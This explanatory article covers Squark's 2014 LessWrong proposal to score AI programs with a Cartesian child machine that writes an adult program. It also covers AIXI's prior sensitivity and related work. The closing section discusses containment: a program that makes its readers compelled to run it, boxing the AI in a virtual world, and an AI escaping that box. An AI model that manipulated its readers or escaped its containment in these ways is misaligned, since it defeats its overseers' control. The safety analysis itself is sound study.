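# Agents with Cartesian Childhood and Physicalist Adulthood: Squark's 2014 Two-Stage Proposal

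## What is naturalized induction, and how did Squark first try to measure it?

In 2014 Squark, a user of the web forum LessWrong, proposed a way to score programs for an AI made of two machines. The child machine only observes and writes a program, and the adult machine later runs this program and acts. Squark scored the child as if it stood outside the physical world, and the adult as a part of it.

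The proposal is part of the work on naturalized induction, the problem of defining how an agent should learn about a universe that contains the agent. The best-known mathematical theory of an ideal agent avoids this problem by sharply separating the agent from everything else. Squark developed the two-machine design after several attempts to do without that separation.

### Agents outside the world

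In the standard model, an agent and an environment take turns, exchanging only percepts and actions. The environment sends a percept, made up of an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter illustrate this in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) with a game in which a player guesses how many of two coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money is the reward. Formally, the agent is a function π from the history of the exchange to the next action, or to probabilities for the next action. The environment μ is a function from the same history to probabilities for the next percept.

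Such an agent is called Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. A human being, by contrast, is one collection of atoms among others. Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Cartesian agent* gives the example that eating a certain kind of mushroom can make a person think differently. A physicalist agent is likewise modelled as part of the physical universe, so its hardware can break and its computations can have side effects.

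To learn, a Cartesian agent needs a prior probability for every environment it might face. Ray Solomonoff's approach gives more weight to simpler hypotheses, where simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity K of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it on a chosen universal computer, called the reference machine. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them, while a long random string almost always has a high K. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment μ receives the weight 2^(−K(μ)). The Solomonoff measure is a probability measure of this kind over computable hypotheses. It depends on the reference machine only up to a constant factor. A second machine can run the first one's programs after reading a translator of some fixed length c, so K rises by at most c bits and a weight falls by at most a factor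 of 2^c. Legg and Hutter expect c to be small for reasonable machines, but the definition puts no limit on it.

Legg-Hutter intelligence is an agent's expected reward across all these environments:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here μ ranges over the computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, and V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ. The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it does well in only one environment, which is complicated. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, gets the highest possible score. At every step, AIXI weighs each environment by its simplicity and its fit with the history so far, considers all possible continuations, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run AIXI, because K is uncomputable.

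### The anvil problem

In *Bridge Collapse*, Rob Bensinger (2014) pictured the model as two Turing machines, Alice the agent and Everett the environment, which exchange bits through their tapes. Everett can affect Alice only by putting bits on her input tape. Alice can model Everett as an enormously complicated machine, but none of her hypotheses has Everett editing her program or smashing her. Both can happen to a real robot, and falling into a volcano would destroy it, not just change its sensor data. The formula for Υ has the same limit because the sum varies μ and holds π fixed. This difficulty is called the anvil problem, after the usual example of an agent that drops an anvil on its own head because it expects its observations to continue afterwards.

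In the comments on Bensinger's post, the user V_V objected that a Cartesian agent can represent its destruction indirectly, as a state of the world in which it can no longer gain reward. Martin, Everitt and Hutter later formalized this idea in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AIXI's environments are semimeasures, so the probabilities of the next percept may add up to less than 1. They interpreted the shortfall as the probability that no further percept arrives and the agent dies. They proved that a reward-maximising agent then behaves as it would if death were a permanent state with reward 0.

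So it is too strong to claim that AIXI has no hypothesis in which it dies, but it still handles death oddly. Shifting all rewards from the range 0 to 1 into the range −1 to 0 would leave an ordinary agent's choices unchanged, yet it makes an agent that knows its environment seek death, because death yields 0, now the highest possible reward. AIXI's estimate of the risk of death along its actual history also tends to 0 whatever the true risk, although it may still treat some untried actions as deadly.

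Bensinger replied to V_V that death is only part of the problem, because a naturalistic reasoner should be able to learn anything useful about the physical conditions of its own computations. A pill that alters an agent's memories leaves it alive and receiving percepts, so a death state does not cover this case. *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, a later theory of naturalized induction by Kosoy and Appel, describes a subtler failure. Throwing a towel over a camera turns every pixel black. This event is very simple to describe in terms of observations, so a hypothesis in which the world behaves quite differently afterwards needs few extra bits. An AIXI-like agent therefore remains unsure whether covering the camera will change the laws of physics.

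AIXI also has trouble with worlds that contain agents like itself. It considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and AIXI's own behaviour cannot be approximated this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that, as a result, none of AIXI's hypotheses describes a world with a second AIXI in it. Rigorous study of these failures is recent. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) set out to formalise the commonly asserted failures and prove that they occur, mainly for a variant of AIXI that treats both its actions and its percepts as draws from the universal distribution.

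### Naturalized induction as an open problem

*Bridge Collapse*, which Bensinger published on 18 February 2014, describes naturalized induction as the task of replacing Cartesian methods of induction with methods that treat the reasoner as a physical thing. Solomonoff induction was the leading formal account of ideal inductive reasoning, so Bensinger thought examining its limits was an essential step towards even defining the problem.

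The replacement would need hypotheses that describe whole worlds, with the agent as an ordinary process inside them, and bridge rules that translate between a physical description of the world and the agent's observations and actions. Bensinger's example is Cai, a pattern of tiles in a cellular automaton (a grid of cells that change state by fixed rules). A Cartesian Cai predicts only which colours it will see next, while a naturalized Cai has hypotheses about which tiles make up its sensor. Under some of these hypotheses, the sequence of colours ends when an anvil lands on those tiles. Cai can then work out that its sensor is worth protecting, without a programmer having to foresee anvils. Bensinger offered no formalism for this, and he thought it was still an open question how bridge rules should work even in principle.

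Squark replied in the comments, pointing to a metric from the year before and announcing an improved version, which appeared three days after Bensinger's post.

### From mappings to programs

Squark's first metric, in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* (2013), was a response to several problems Squark saw in Legg-Hutter intelligence. One was the anvil problem. Another was that the formula sets no limit on computing resources. It rates a mapping from histories to actions, even if that mapping takes forever to compute or is uncomputable, as AIXI's is. Squark also objected that utility depends on actions and observations rather than on the universe itself, which encourages an agent to tamper with its own inputs.

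To address the resource problem, Squark adopted Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's approach of fixing a computer and scoring the programs it could run, since those programs are limited by the computer's speed and memory. To address the anvil problem, Orseau and Ring made the agent part of the universe, but Squark found their framework too general without some constraint on how that universe behaves. As a constraint, Squark added a tentative model of the hardware, which the agent trusts as if it had already seen the model hold for some time.

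Squark's score therefore measures how good a program is as an answer to the practical question "what should I program into my robot?", whereas Legg and Hutter's measures how good a mapping is. The program's intelligence becomes the value of the decision to load it, so every dispute about how to value decisions also applies to the score.

One option is to average utility over the universes in which the robot contains the program. But this credits a program with whatever tends to accompany it. If pink unicorns like to build robots with a certain program, and pink unicorns have high utility, the program scores well even if it does nothing. Another option is to imagine a miracle that puts the program into the robot in every universe, regardless of what came before. This goes wrong when someone in the universe has predicted the program and acted on the prediction, because the miracle changes the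 program but not the prediction.

Squark turned to updateless decision theory (UDT), which values a choice by the consequences of the agent's algorithm producing it, judged from the prior without updating on what the agent has seen. Working out those consequences involves a logical counterfactual, the supposition that a given computation has a given output. Since a deterministic computation has only one output, the supposition may be mathematically false, and using it requires probabilities for mathematical statements that limited reasoning has not settled. The 2013 metric contained a version of UDT that Squark soon found unsatisfactory.

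### The metric of February 2014

The version in *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT*, which Squark posted on 21 February 2014, borrows its treatment of mathematical uncertainty from another LessWrong user, Benja. In this treatment, a fair coin toss decides whether each statement in a formal system is true, and any assignment of truth values that contains a contradiction of length D or less is discarded. With a moderate D, it is clear what a given choice would lead to, but not yet which choice the algorithm makes. Squark evaluates utility at the largest D for which the supposed choice still has a positive probability.

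The other ingredient is an innate model N, a description of how the robot's hardware works. It might consist of the rules of a Turing machine, with the contents of its sensory registers left open. Squark's reasoning was that nobody can program a machine without some idea of how it operates, while complete confidence in N would leave nothing to learn. N therefore comes with a timescale t over which the agent expects it to hold. Each hypothesis H about the history of the universe has the weight

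2^(−L(H)) · (1 − e^(−t(H)/t))

where L(H) is the length of H in bits and t(H) is the time for which H remains compatible with N. The first factor favours short hypotheses, as in the Solomonoff measure. The second favours hypotheses on which the hardware works as described. With t at 100 steps, a hypothesis that agrees with N for 1,000 steps keeps practically all its weight, one that agrees for 100 steps keeps 63 per cent, and one that agrees for a single step keeps 1 per cent.

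A factor of 100 corresponds to fewer than seven bits of program, so a hypothesis under which the hardware fails almost at once can still outweigh a sensible one if it is seven bits shorter. To offset a difference of d bits, t has to be around 2^d. When a commenter raised this kind of worry about short hypotheses, Squark replied that the agent's data would eliminate the wrong ones and that t has to be large enough. Squark also suspected that there is a critical value of t above which an agent can build on what it already knows.

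A program's score is its expected utility under these weights, on the logical supposition that the robot starts out running it. The robot can now break, so the metric is no longer Cartesian in the old sense. But utility is defined in terms of N. If N doesn't allow for the robot's destruction, an agent that discovers it can be destroyed runs into what Squark called a "weak anvil problem", where its picture of the world fails and its behavior becomes unpredictable.

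### Two universes in place of one

Two weeks later, on 8 March 2014, Squark listed the defects of this metric and replaced it. There was no easy way to determine t. Favouring hypotheses that agree with N is a form of updating, which UDT is supposed to avoid. The metric also mishandled bargains with universes in which the agent does not exist. The standard puzzle is counterfactual mugging, in which a reliable predictor tosses a coin, asks for money on tails, and on heads pays a larger sum to anyone who would have paid on tails. UDT recommends paying, but the metric could fail to if the agent did not exist in the heads universe.

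The last defect was the most damaging for a physicalist. After even a small violation of N at a very early time, the agent had no grounds for trusting its own mind. Squark imagined an N that describes a human brain down to its particle physics. If this brain turns out to be a simulation that is accurate only at the level of molecules, it has no grounds for trusting its own thinking, even though that thinking may work as well as before.

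The new metric is

I_U(q) = E_T[ E_D[ E_L[ U(Y(D)) | Q(X(T)) = q ] ] | N ]

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- q is the program whose intelligence is in question.
- Y(D) is the physical universe, an infinite sequence of numbers that a program D generates. U(Y(D)), a number from 0 to 1, is its utility.
- X(T) is the Platonic universe, a sequence that another program T generates and in which the agent's hardware always obeys its own rules. Q reads off the code in the machine, for example the program in its memory at time 0.
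- E_L is the expected utility on the logical supposition that this code is q.
- E_D averages over D with the plain Solomonoff measure, under no condition whatever.
- E_T averages over T with the Solomonoff measure as well, but only over programs compatible with N.

In the February version, a single universe had to obey the hardware's rules and also be free to break them, and the parameter t set the balance. In the two-stage version, the rules always hold in X and get no special treatment in Y, so t is no longer needed. The hardware in Y may malfunction, be crushed by an anvil, or not exist at all. Only Y counts towards utility. A program that lets its robot come to harm therefore lowers its score wherever the harm reduces utility in a physical universe, so the score rewards protecting the hardware without a separate rule.

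No signal passes from X to Y, but they may contain the same computation. For example, T might simulate a programmer who deliberates and then loads code into an ideal robot, while D simulates a messier world in which the same deliberation ends with code in a breakable robot. If the deliberation yields q in X, it also yields q in Y, so the relevant utility is that of a world where a breakable robot runs q. If D contains nothing that resembles the process in T, supposing that the deliberation yields q should make no difference, and D adds the same amount to every program's score. Squark expected a typical T to be a simple universe containing a perfect copy of the agent, and expected this universe to serve as an approximate model of how the imperfect copies in Y come about.

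To compute E_L, Squark compares, for each binary digit of the utility, proofs that the supposition implies a 1 with proofs that it implies a 0, giving shorter proofs more weight. This weighting is essential because the supposition is false when T produces some other program. A false statement implies anything, so one could prove both answers by running T to the end. The definition gives sensible values only if proofs that reason directly from q to its consequences are shorter than proofs that run T to the end. In February, Squark had defended a similar assumption with simple examples. It holds in those examples, but they do not show that it holds in general.

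Because of the second universe, U must now assign a value to every possible Y, including universes nothing like the one its designers had in mind. Squark sketched a way to extend a utility function to these cases, using the example of an agent that cares about patterns in the Game of Life, a cellular automaton. The extended function decodes any Y as a history of the grid, applies the original utility to the cells that obey the rules of Life, and values the remaining cells by a separate rule, which may give them zero. Squark acknowledged that the difficulty of defining utility over the world had returned in another form.

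Fixing U in advance has another drawback, which Squark had noticed in 2013. For some utility functions a very simple program is optimal, so a high score doesn't indicate intelligence. The March post therefore includes a version with no particular goal. The machine has an attached storage device, and N requires only that this device initially hold a valid program u for computing utility. The formula replaces U(Y(D)) with u(Y(D); X(T)), which reads u from the Platonic universe and applies it to the physical one. The average over T now covers many goals, so a program does well by reading the storage and pursuing whatever goal it finds there. Squark called the result a "proto-agent". Until a copy of the program has read its storage, it cannot tell which of the other copies, across all possible universes, share its goal and count as the same agent. The design with a child and an adult machine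 keeps this storage, and both machines can read it.

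## How do the child machine and the adult machine work?

On 22 March 2014, two weeks after posting the metric with two universes, Squark described a flaw in it and proposed a repair. The metric depends on an arbitrary choice of reference machine, the universal computer used to define the Solomonoff measure. Squark wanted this choice to matter little. An agent with a high score should converge to the right model of its universe whatever prior it starts with. But under the 8 March metric, an unlucky choice could give the top score to a program that cannot learn.

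### A prior that picks the winner

If the task is only to predict, an odd reference machine does little lasting harm. An ideal predictor considers every computable hypothesis and shifts weight towards those that fit the observations. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) shows that, for a deterministic sequence, the probabilities this predictor assigns to wrong next symbols add up, over all time, to at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. A reference machine that makes the true hypothesis seven bits longer divides w by 128, which raises the bound by only about 4.9. The prior can have a large effect in the short term, but observations eventually outweigh it.

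Squark's metric rates a program by its expected utility under the prior, before the robot has observed anything. If the prior gives one universe nearly all the weight, the best program is one that does very well in that universe. A real robot has limited memory and speed, so this program may leave out everything it needs to model a different universe, in which case it could not learn from later observations.

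Squark's example is a universe of creatures called Snarks. When Snarks see a robot whose machine code is all zeros, they immediately produce a huge pile of utilons, or units of utility. When they see a robot with any other code, they eat it and produce a huge pile of negative utilons. Under a prior that makes this universe very probable, the all-zero program gets the highest intelligence score, even though it is "everything but intelligent".

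The example depends on the agent being physical. *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* had already pointed out that a physical agent's computations take time and have side effects. The Snarks respond to the code itself, so they eat an agent whose program contains a single 1, even if it behaves exactly like the all-zero program. Legg and Hutter's measure rates only the mapping from histories to actions, so it gives both programs the same score.

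A prior that favours Snarks is strange but legitimate as a Solomonoff measure because, as Squark observed, one can give any finite collection of computable universes any non-zero probabilities that add up to less than 1. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove a similar lemma for the environments that AIXI considers: a universal prior remains universal after one mixes in a large extra share of any chosen environment. They use it to build a prior under which deviating from a chosen policy probably brings zero reward forever, much as the Snarks punish any code other than zeros.

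The bias can come from a small change to the reference machine. For example, a machine could generate the Snark universe unless its program begins with seven 1s, in which case it skips them and runs the rest normally. A random program begins with seven 1s one time in 128, so the Snark universe gets more than 99 per cent of the weight. The machine can still run every program, but each one needs seven extra bits. The same seven-bit change added 4.9 to the predictor's lifetime bound.

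The metric of 8 March contains two Solomonoff measures, one over physical universes and one over Platonic universes, and Squark thought that only the second was a problem. The metric averages utility over physical universes, weighted by the first measure. Doubling a universe's weight has the same effect as doubling its utility, so Squark was content to treat this prior as part of the utility function. The prior over Platonic universes determines where the agent appears in the physical universes. A program gains or loses utility only in physical universes that share the process by which the Platonic machine gets its code. If nearly all the Platonic weight lies on a process that belongs to a Snark world, Snark worlds dominate the score even when the prior over physical universes is sensible.

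Squark also described the problem from an engineer's point of view. A new AI that knows only how its own hardware and software work might make irreversible mistakes before it learns enough to avoid them. Ideally, its makers would give it all their knowledge from the start, but this might be very difficult. The alternative is to let a program gather knowledge before anything acts on that knowledge.

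### The two machines

Squark divided the hardware into a child machine and an adult machine. Both receive the same inputs and can read the storage device that holds the program for computing utility, but only the adult machine has output channels. The child machine can also read the adult machine's internal state, or at least what the adult machine sends through its output channels.

The child machine has unlimited write access to a template memory, but nothing it writes there immediately affects the adult machine. At a single moment, the end of childhood, the system copies the contents of the template memory into the adult machine's instruction space, and the adult machine begins to run them. A human operator, or something else outside both machines, determines when this happens.

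A child that only watched an idle robot would learn little about what the robot's actions do. Squark therefore suggested loading the adult machine with a "demo" program during childhood. This program explores and uses the output channels in various ways, while the child observes the outputs and the inputs that follow. If the demo program turns a wheel and the camera image shifts, the child has data on how the two are connected. The demo program need not be intelligent, since its purpose is to give the child as much information as possible.

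In Squark's design, one program writes another, although the words "child" and "adult" suggest a single agent that grows up and comes to see itself as part of the physical world. The child program runs on the child machine from the start, and its only task is to observe and to prepare the adult program. The adult program may look nothing like the child program. It can contain the child's findings as stored data, such as a model of the local physics, or it can behave in a way that suits the world the child observed. It can also keep learning, because the adult machine keeps its input channels.

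The new metric scores only the child program. The adult program's consequences affect that score, so a child program scores well if it writes good adult programs across the many worlds in which it might run.

### The formula

The new metric is

I(q) = E_HX[ E_HY(Ec(X))[ E_L[ U(Y, Eu(X)) | Q(X, t(X)) = Q*(X; q) ] ] | N ]

The letter E has two uses here. E_HX, E_HY and E_L are expected values, while Ec(X) and Eu(X) are programs in the storage device, which Squark also called E. The symbols have the following meanings:

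- q is the child program whose intelligence is in question.
- HX is a hypothesis that generates the Platonic universe X. It is a program for a fixed universal computer C.
- X is a sequence of bits that encodes the state of both machines over time, together with t(X), the time at which childhood ends.
- N is the full set of rules for the hardware, including the reprogramming of the adult machine at t(X). The average over HX covers only hypotheses compatible with N.
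- Ec(X) is a universal computer in the form of a program, a "virtual machine" that the storage device in X contains.
- HY is a hypothesis that generates the physical universe Y. It is a program for Ec(X), which therefore determines how much weight each physical universe receives.
- Eu(X) is the program for computing utility, also in the storage device.
- U(Y, Eu(X)) is the result of applying that program to Y.
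- Q(X, t(X)) is what the template memory in X contains when childhood ends.
- Q*(X; q) is what the template memory would contain if q had produced it from the inputs that the child machine receives in X.
- E_L is the expected utility on the logical supposition to the right of the vertical bar.

To score q, one takes a hypothesis HX and generates X, which gives a complete record of the child machine's inputs up to the end of childhood. One then runs q on those inputs, under the rules of the child machine, to get the program p that it writes. Next, one supposes that the template memory in X contains p and estimates the utility of a physical universe Y on that supposition. The score is the average of this estimate over Y and then over X. As in the metric of 8 March, X and Y are connected only through computations that occur in both.

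Placing the virtual machine in the storage device lets the designers supply the prior over physical universes along with the goal. The computer C remains outside the storage device and still sets the prior over Platonic universes. Squark relies on the childhood stage to compensate for a bad choice of C.

For E_L, Squark suggested evidence logic, a method from the earlier post *Overcoming the Loebian obstacle using evidence logic*. Like the method of 8 March, it weighs proofs for a sentence against proofs of its negation, and each extra bit of length halves a proof's weight. If the only proof for a sentence is 10 bits long and the only proof against it is 12 bits long, the first has four times the weight of the second, so the sentence gets a probability of 0.8. Real proofs are much longer, but the ratio works the same way.

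Evidence logic also counts evidence about evidence. A proof that a sentence has a probability of at least p supports the sentence with strength p. Squark wanted an agent to be able to rely on another reasoner's conclusion without seeing the proof. Löb's theorem stops an agent from doing this in general within an ordinary formal system. Evidence logic is also defined for inconsistent assumptions, which the new metric needs because its supposition, like the one of 8 March, can be false. The method can produce a range of probabilities where E_L needs a single number, although Squark believed the two ends of the range are equal in many interesting cases.

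### Fixing the output and leaving the code open

The 8 March metric used the condition Q(X(T)) = q, which means that the machine's code is q. The new condition concerns only the contents of the template memory, so the child machine may be running any program that writes what q would have written there.

Suppose that the Snarks inspected the child machine and gave a reward whenever its code was all zeros. Under a condition that fixed the child's code, the all-zero program would again collect the reward, whatever it wrote. Squark's condition is only that the template contains whatever an all-zero child program would have written. It doesn't place the zeros in the child machine, so the program gets no credit for them. Side effects of a child program's source code therefore cannot raise the program's score.

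Side effects of the adult program still count, as a physicalist would want. If the Snarks inspect the adult machine, a child that writes an all-zero adult program earns their reward, and this counts as a good decision under the metric. The child has written a program that suits its world, as an engineer who knew about the Snarks would.

In one respect, the child metric returns to the approach of Legg and Hutter, because a child program matters through its mapping from what it observes to what it writes. The child in effect has one action, delivering a program at the end of childhood. But the child machine must be able to compute the mapping in the time available. A child program that would write an excellent template an hour after childhood ends gets credit only for what is in the template at the time of copying. Two child programs that always write the same templates should receive the same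 score, unless E_L introduces a difference because one of them is easier to prove things about.

This definition is coherent partly because the child machine has no output channels. The formula runs q on the inputs that the child machine receives in X, even if a different program was running there. This would be a mistake for an agent that acts, since different actions would have led to different inputs. The child sends nothing out before the end of childhood, so the formula can use one record of its inputs for every child program. The demo program does act, but it is part of the hypothesis and stays the same whichever q the formula evaluates.

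Squark called the child Cartesian because the metric treats its hardware as perfectly reliable and its code as having no side effects. A real child machine is a physical object. It gives off heat, someone could read its memory, and an anvil could crush it. None of this affects the calculation of Q*(X; q), where the child always follows the rules in N and its only product is the template, so a child program gains nothing by guarding against its own destruction.

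The adult is physicalist because its program affects utility by being present in the physical universe, where the adult machine can break and other creatures can react to its code. Like the 8 March metric, the score can therefore reward protecting the adult machine, but it doesn't account for anvils that fall on the child.

### A toy calculation

A reader asked Squark to do the calculation for a fully specified device, such as a 32-bit adder circuit or a thermostat. Squark answered that a literal calculation would be very complicated, because Solomonoff probabilities are uncomputable and the right definition of logical probabilities was perhaps not yet settled. Squark thought a simplified version that replaced the Solomonoff measure with a computable set of hypotheses might demonstrate the idea.

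The following example is not Squark's, and it simplifies much more. It merges the Platonic and physical universes, so a program runs in the world where the robot is. There are only two possible worlds, the Snark world and an ordinary one. The all-zero program earns a utility of 1 in the Snark world and 0 in the ordinary world, where it does nothing. A learning program earns 0.9 in the ordinary world and 0 in the Snark world, where the Snarks eat the robot before the program can learn anything about them.

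| Program | Utility in the Snark world | Utility in the ordinary world | Score with the Snark world at 0.99 | Score with the Snark world at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-zero program, loaded directly | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Learning program, loaded directly | 0 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 0.891 |
| Child program that observes and then writes the fitting program | 1 | 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.901 |

The first two rows use the old metric, under which the designers must choose a program before anyone has observed the world. If the prior probability of the Snark world is 0.99, the all-zero program scores 0.99 and the learning program scores 0.009. If it is 0.01, the learning program scores higher, by 0.891 to 0.01. The ranking changes at a prior of about 0.47, so which program counts as more intelligent under the old metric depends on the prior.

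The third row uses the new metric. The child sees which world it is in, writes zeros if there are Snarks, and writes the learning program otherwise. Its score is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.999 under the first prior and 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.901 under the second. A child that always writes the same program scores no higher than that program does in the first two rows. The observing child therefore scores higher under both priors, and under any other prior that gives both worlds some weight.

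This result requires that the child's inputs reveal which world it is in before childhood ends, and that the Snarks leave the robot alone until then. A demo program would contain something other than zeros, so Snarks who inspected the adult machine during childhood would eat it at once.

The prior still affects how much the child gains by observing. If the Snark world has probability 0.99, a child that ignores its inputs and always writes zeros scores 0.99, which is 0.009 less than the observing child. If the probability rises to 0.999999, the difference falls below one millionth.

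## Do the post's claims for the two-stage design hold?

Squark introduced the childhood stage to make the score depend only weakly on the reference machine, but did not prove that it has this effect. In the post, Squark wrote that a theorem on this would be very valuable, partly because it would show that "weak dependence" has a definite meaning. In a later comment, Squark said they believed the formalism avoids "strong prior sensitivity", but again gave no proof. Nobody appears to have published one since.

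### The missing theorem

If utilities lie between 0 and 1, a new reference machine changes every program's score by at most a constant factor, because it changes the weight of every hypothesis by at most a constant factor. But the metric of 8 March satisfies the same bound, and a seven-bit change there was enough to give the all-zero program the top score. A useful theorem would therefore have to concern the ranking of programs. For example, it might be that the best child program under one reference machine is nearly the best under any other, provided that childhood is long enough.

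Without further conditions, that statement is false. The following counterexample is not Squark's. Suppose the Snarks arrive just as childhood ends. Until then their world looks exactly like the ordinary one, so the child machine receives the same inputs in both worlds and writes the same program in both. With the utilities of the toy calculation, a child that always writes zeros, or always writes the learning program, gets exactly the score that program gets without a childhood. Zeros win if the Snark world's prior probability is 0.99, and the learning program wins if it is 0.01. A longer childhood doesn't help, because a reference machine can just as easily favour a world in which the Snarks come later.

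Childhood does help when the worlds look different early on. Suppose Snarks leave tracks, and each day without tracks is half as likely in their world as in the ordinary one. A prior of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 in favour of Snarks, and every day without tracks halves these odds. Zeros are the better choice while the odds are above 0.9 to 1. After seven such days the odds are 99 to 128, or about 0.77 to 1, and the child should write the learning program. So it takes about seven days of observation to overcome seven bits of bias in the reference machine. A theorem might hold for worlds whose differences become observable at some minimum rate during childhood.

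Such a theorem would also have to account for the child's hardware, because Squark's point about limited memory applies to the child too. In the toy calculation, a strong enough prior reduces the gain from observing to less than a millionth. If the code for observing takes up memory that could otherwise improve the score by a hundred-thousandth, the best child program doesn't observe. The prior then decides the outcome, even though the inputs would have revealed which world the child was in.

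### Does AIXI escape the problem?

Squark thought the problem came from limited computing resources and physical side effects, and called it "markedly different from what happens with AIXI". A year later, Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has a severe version of the same problem.

Their main result concerns what they call the dogmatic prior. Take any computable policy π, any number ε above 0 and any universal mixture ξ, which is a weighted average of all the environments AIXI considers. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After any history in which the agent has followed π, and in which π still has an expected future reward above ε according to ξ, the only optimal action under ξ′ is the one that π prescribes. The new mixture is

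ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

where ν is an environment that copies ξ as long as the agent follows π and gives zero reward forever after the first deviation.

ν and ξ give every percept the same probability while the agent follows π, so no observation can change their relative weights. The share of ν stays at 1/(1 + ε), which is about 99 per cent when ε is 0.01. The expected reward from deviating is then at most 0.0099. If π is to do nothing, AIXI does nothing as long as it expects a reward of more than 0.01 from inaction.

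The reference machine behind this prior need not be very strange. Leike and Hutter calculated that it can run the original machine's programs with log₂(1/ε) extra bits, rounded up. When ε is 1/128, that is seven bits, the same number as for the machine that favours Snarks.

The result also undermines Legg-Hutter intelligence as an objective measure. An AIXI that uses one universal mixture can score arbitrarily close to the minimum under another. Conversely, any computable policy, including doing nothing, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum under a suitably chosen mixture. If only rewards within a fixed number of steps count, some mixture makes all policies equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl, a version of AIXI with bounded resources, from taking any action.

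Squark was right that AIXI never lacks the capacity to model a different universe. AIXI also learns to predict the value of the policy it follows. But it may never try the action that would show its prior to be wrong, so the prior's bias can last forever. AIXI does avoid this problem in some cases. For example, it succeeds at sequence prediction if it maximizes only the next reward, because the threat of later punishment then doesn't affect its choices.

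This comparison partly favours Squark's design. The child chooses no actions during childhood, so a dogmatic prior cannot stop it from seeing what happens when the demo program tries something. Leike and Hutter recommend adding extra exploration to AIXI to address the same problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives the example of Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current weights and acts on it for a while. But exploration can be dangerous. An exploring agent called BayesExp approaches optimal average performance whatever the reference machine, but only by taking actions it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

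### Irreversible mistakes

Squark also hoped that childhood would protect a new AI from irreversible mistakes. The child program can't make any while it only watches, but the demo program operates the robot's outputs without understanding the world and might drive the robot down a flight of stairs. If the designers make the demo program cautious enough to avoid this, the child may never learn about stairs, and the adult program may be the first to encounter them.

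*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) studies a learner that can ask for help instead. It opens with a simple example of a trap. In one environment, an agent gets a reward of 1 each round it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it gets 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of avoiding the trap, so no algorithm does well in both. Many theoretical guarantees for reinforcement learning assume there are no traps, or don't count a trap against the learner in later episodes. Algorithms designed for such guarantees tend to enter every trap they encounter.

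In Kosoy's setting, the agent can either act or delegate the round to an advisor. If it delegates, it sees which action the advisor takes and what happens next. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions, and the agent sees the current state.
- The truth is one of N hypotheses that the agent starts with, each of which describes both the environment and the advisor's behaviour.
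- The advisor never takes an action that destroys value in the long run.
- In every state, there is some action that is optimal in the long run and that the advisor takes with a probability above p.

The agent repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers, the advisor might take that action. If so, the action is safe, because the advisor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates to the advisor. It also discards hypotheses whose probability falls too low.

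The measure of success is regret, the difference between the expected utility of the best policy and that of the agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewards one round later count γ times as much, so the agent in effect plans over about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. If γ is close enough to 1, then under every one of the N hypotheses

regret < C · (N⁶ · ln N · (1/p + A) · (t + 1))^(1/4) · (1 − γ)^(1/4)

Here C is a constant, A is the number of actions, and t measures the loss from a recoverable mistake. As the planning horizon grows, the regret goes to 0. The number of delegations grows only as the fourth root of the horizon, so the agent needs help in a shrinking share of rounds.

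With a horizon of 100 million rounds, the last factor is 0.01. But the bound grows quickly with the number of hypotheses. For N = 100, the N⁶ term alone contributes a factor of 1,000, so even if one ignores the other factors, the bound is uninformative until the horizon exceeds a trillion rounds. The agent may do much better than the bound in practice.

The advisor provides information that Squark's demo program doesn't. A child that sees the demo program take an action learns only what happened next, while Kosoy's agent can infer that an action is safe because a trustworthy advisor might take it. A human operator who controlled the adult machine's outputs during childhood could give the child similar information. But the child would still have to finish learning before its program takes over, while Kosoy's agent can ask for help whenever it reaches an unfamiliar state.

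However, Kosoy's theorem doesn't fill the gap in Squark's metric. Its agent is Cartesian, and its environments respond only to the agent's actions, so they can't include creatures that read the agent's code. The theorem also avoids the problem of bad priors over all computable worlds by starting from a finite list of hypotheses. Kosoy argues that a learner needs some prior knowledge to avoid traps, and the advisor is a way to supply it.

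### Is a child without outputs safe?

Squark suggested that the child would be less dangerous than an adult AI because it has no output channels. Its designers could make it even safer by discarding the contents of the template memory, so that the adult program never runs. Squark added that a child "cannot create output channels because it is Cartesian".

That last step does not follow. The child is Cartesian only in how the metric scores it, which doesn't change the physics of the machine. The metric gives a child program no credit for influencing the world through the machine's heat, so designers who select programs by score have no reason to expect one that tries to do this. But the metric doesn't penalise such effects either, so a program could have harmful side effects by accident and still get the highest score.

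The score still counts the consequences of what the child writes, which can include the reactions of people who read the adult program while it is in the child's memory. Squark acknowledged this risk with the example of a program that makes anyone who reads it feel compelled to run it. Throwing away the template does not remove the risk if someone has already seen a copy.

Squark's remedy was to let both machines interact only with a virtual world and to give the AI a prior that strongly favoured this world, so that the AI would have no reason to infer that the real one exists. Squark conceded that this would fail if the AI found a method of escape that worked in a large variety of universes.

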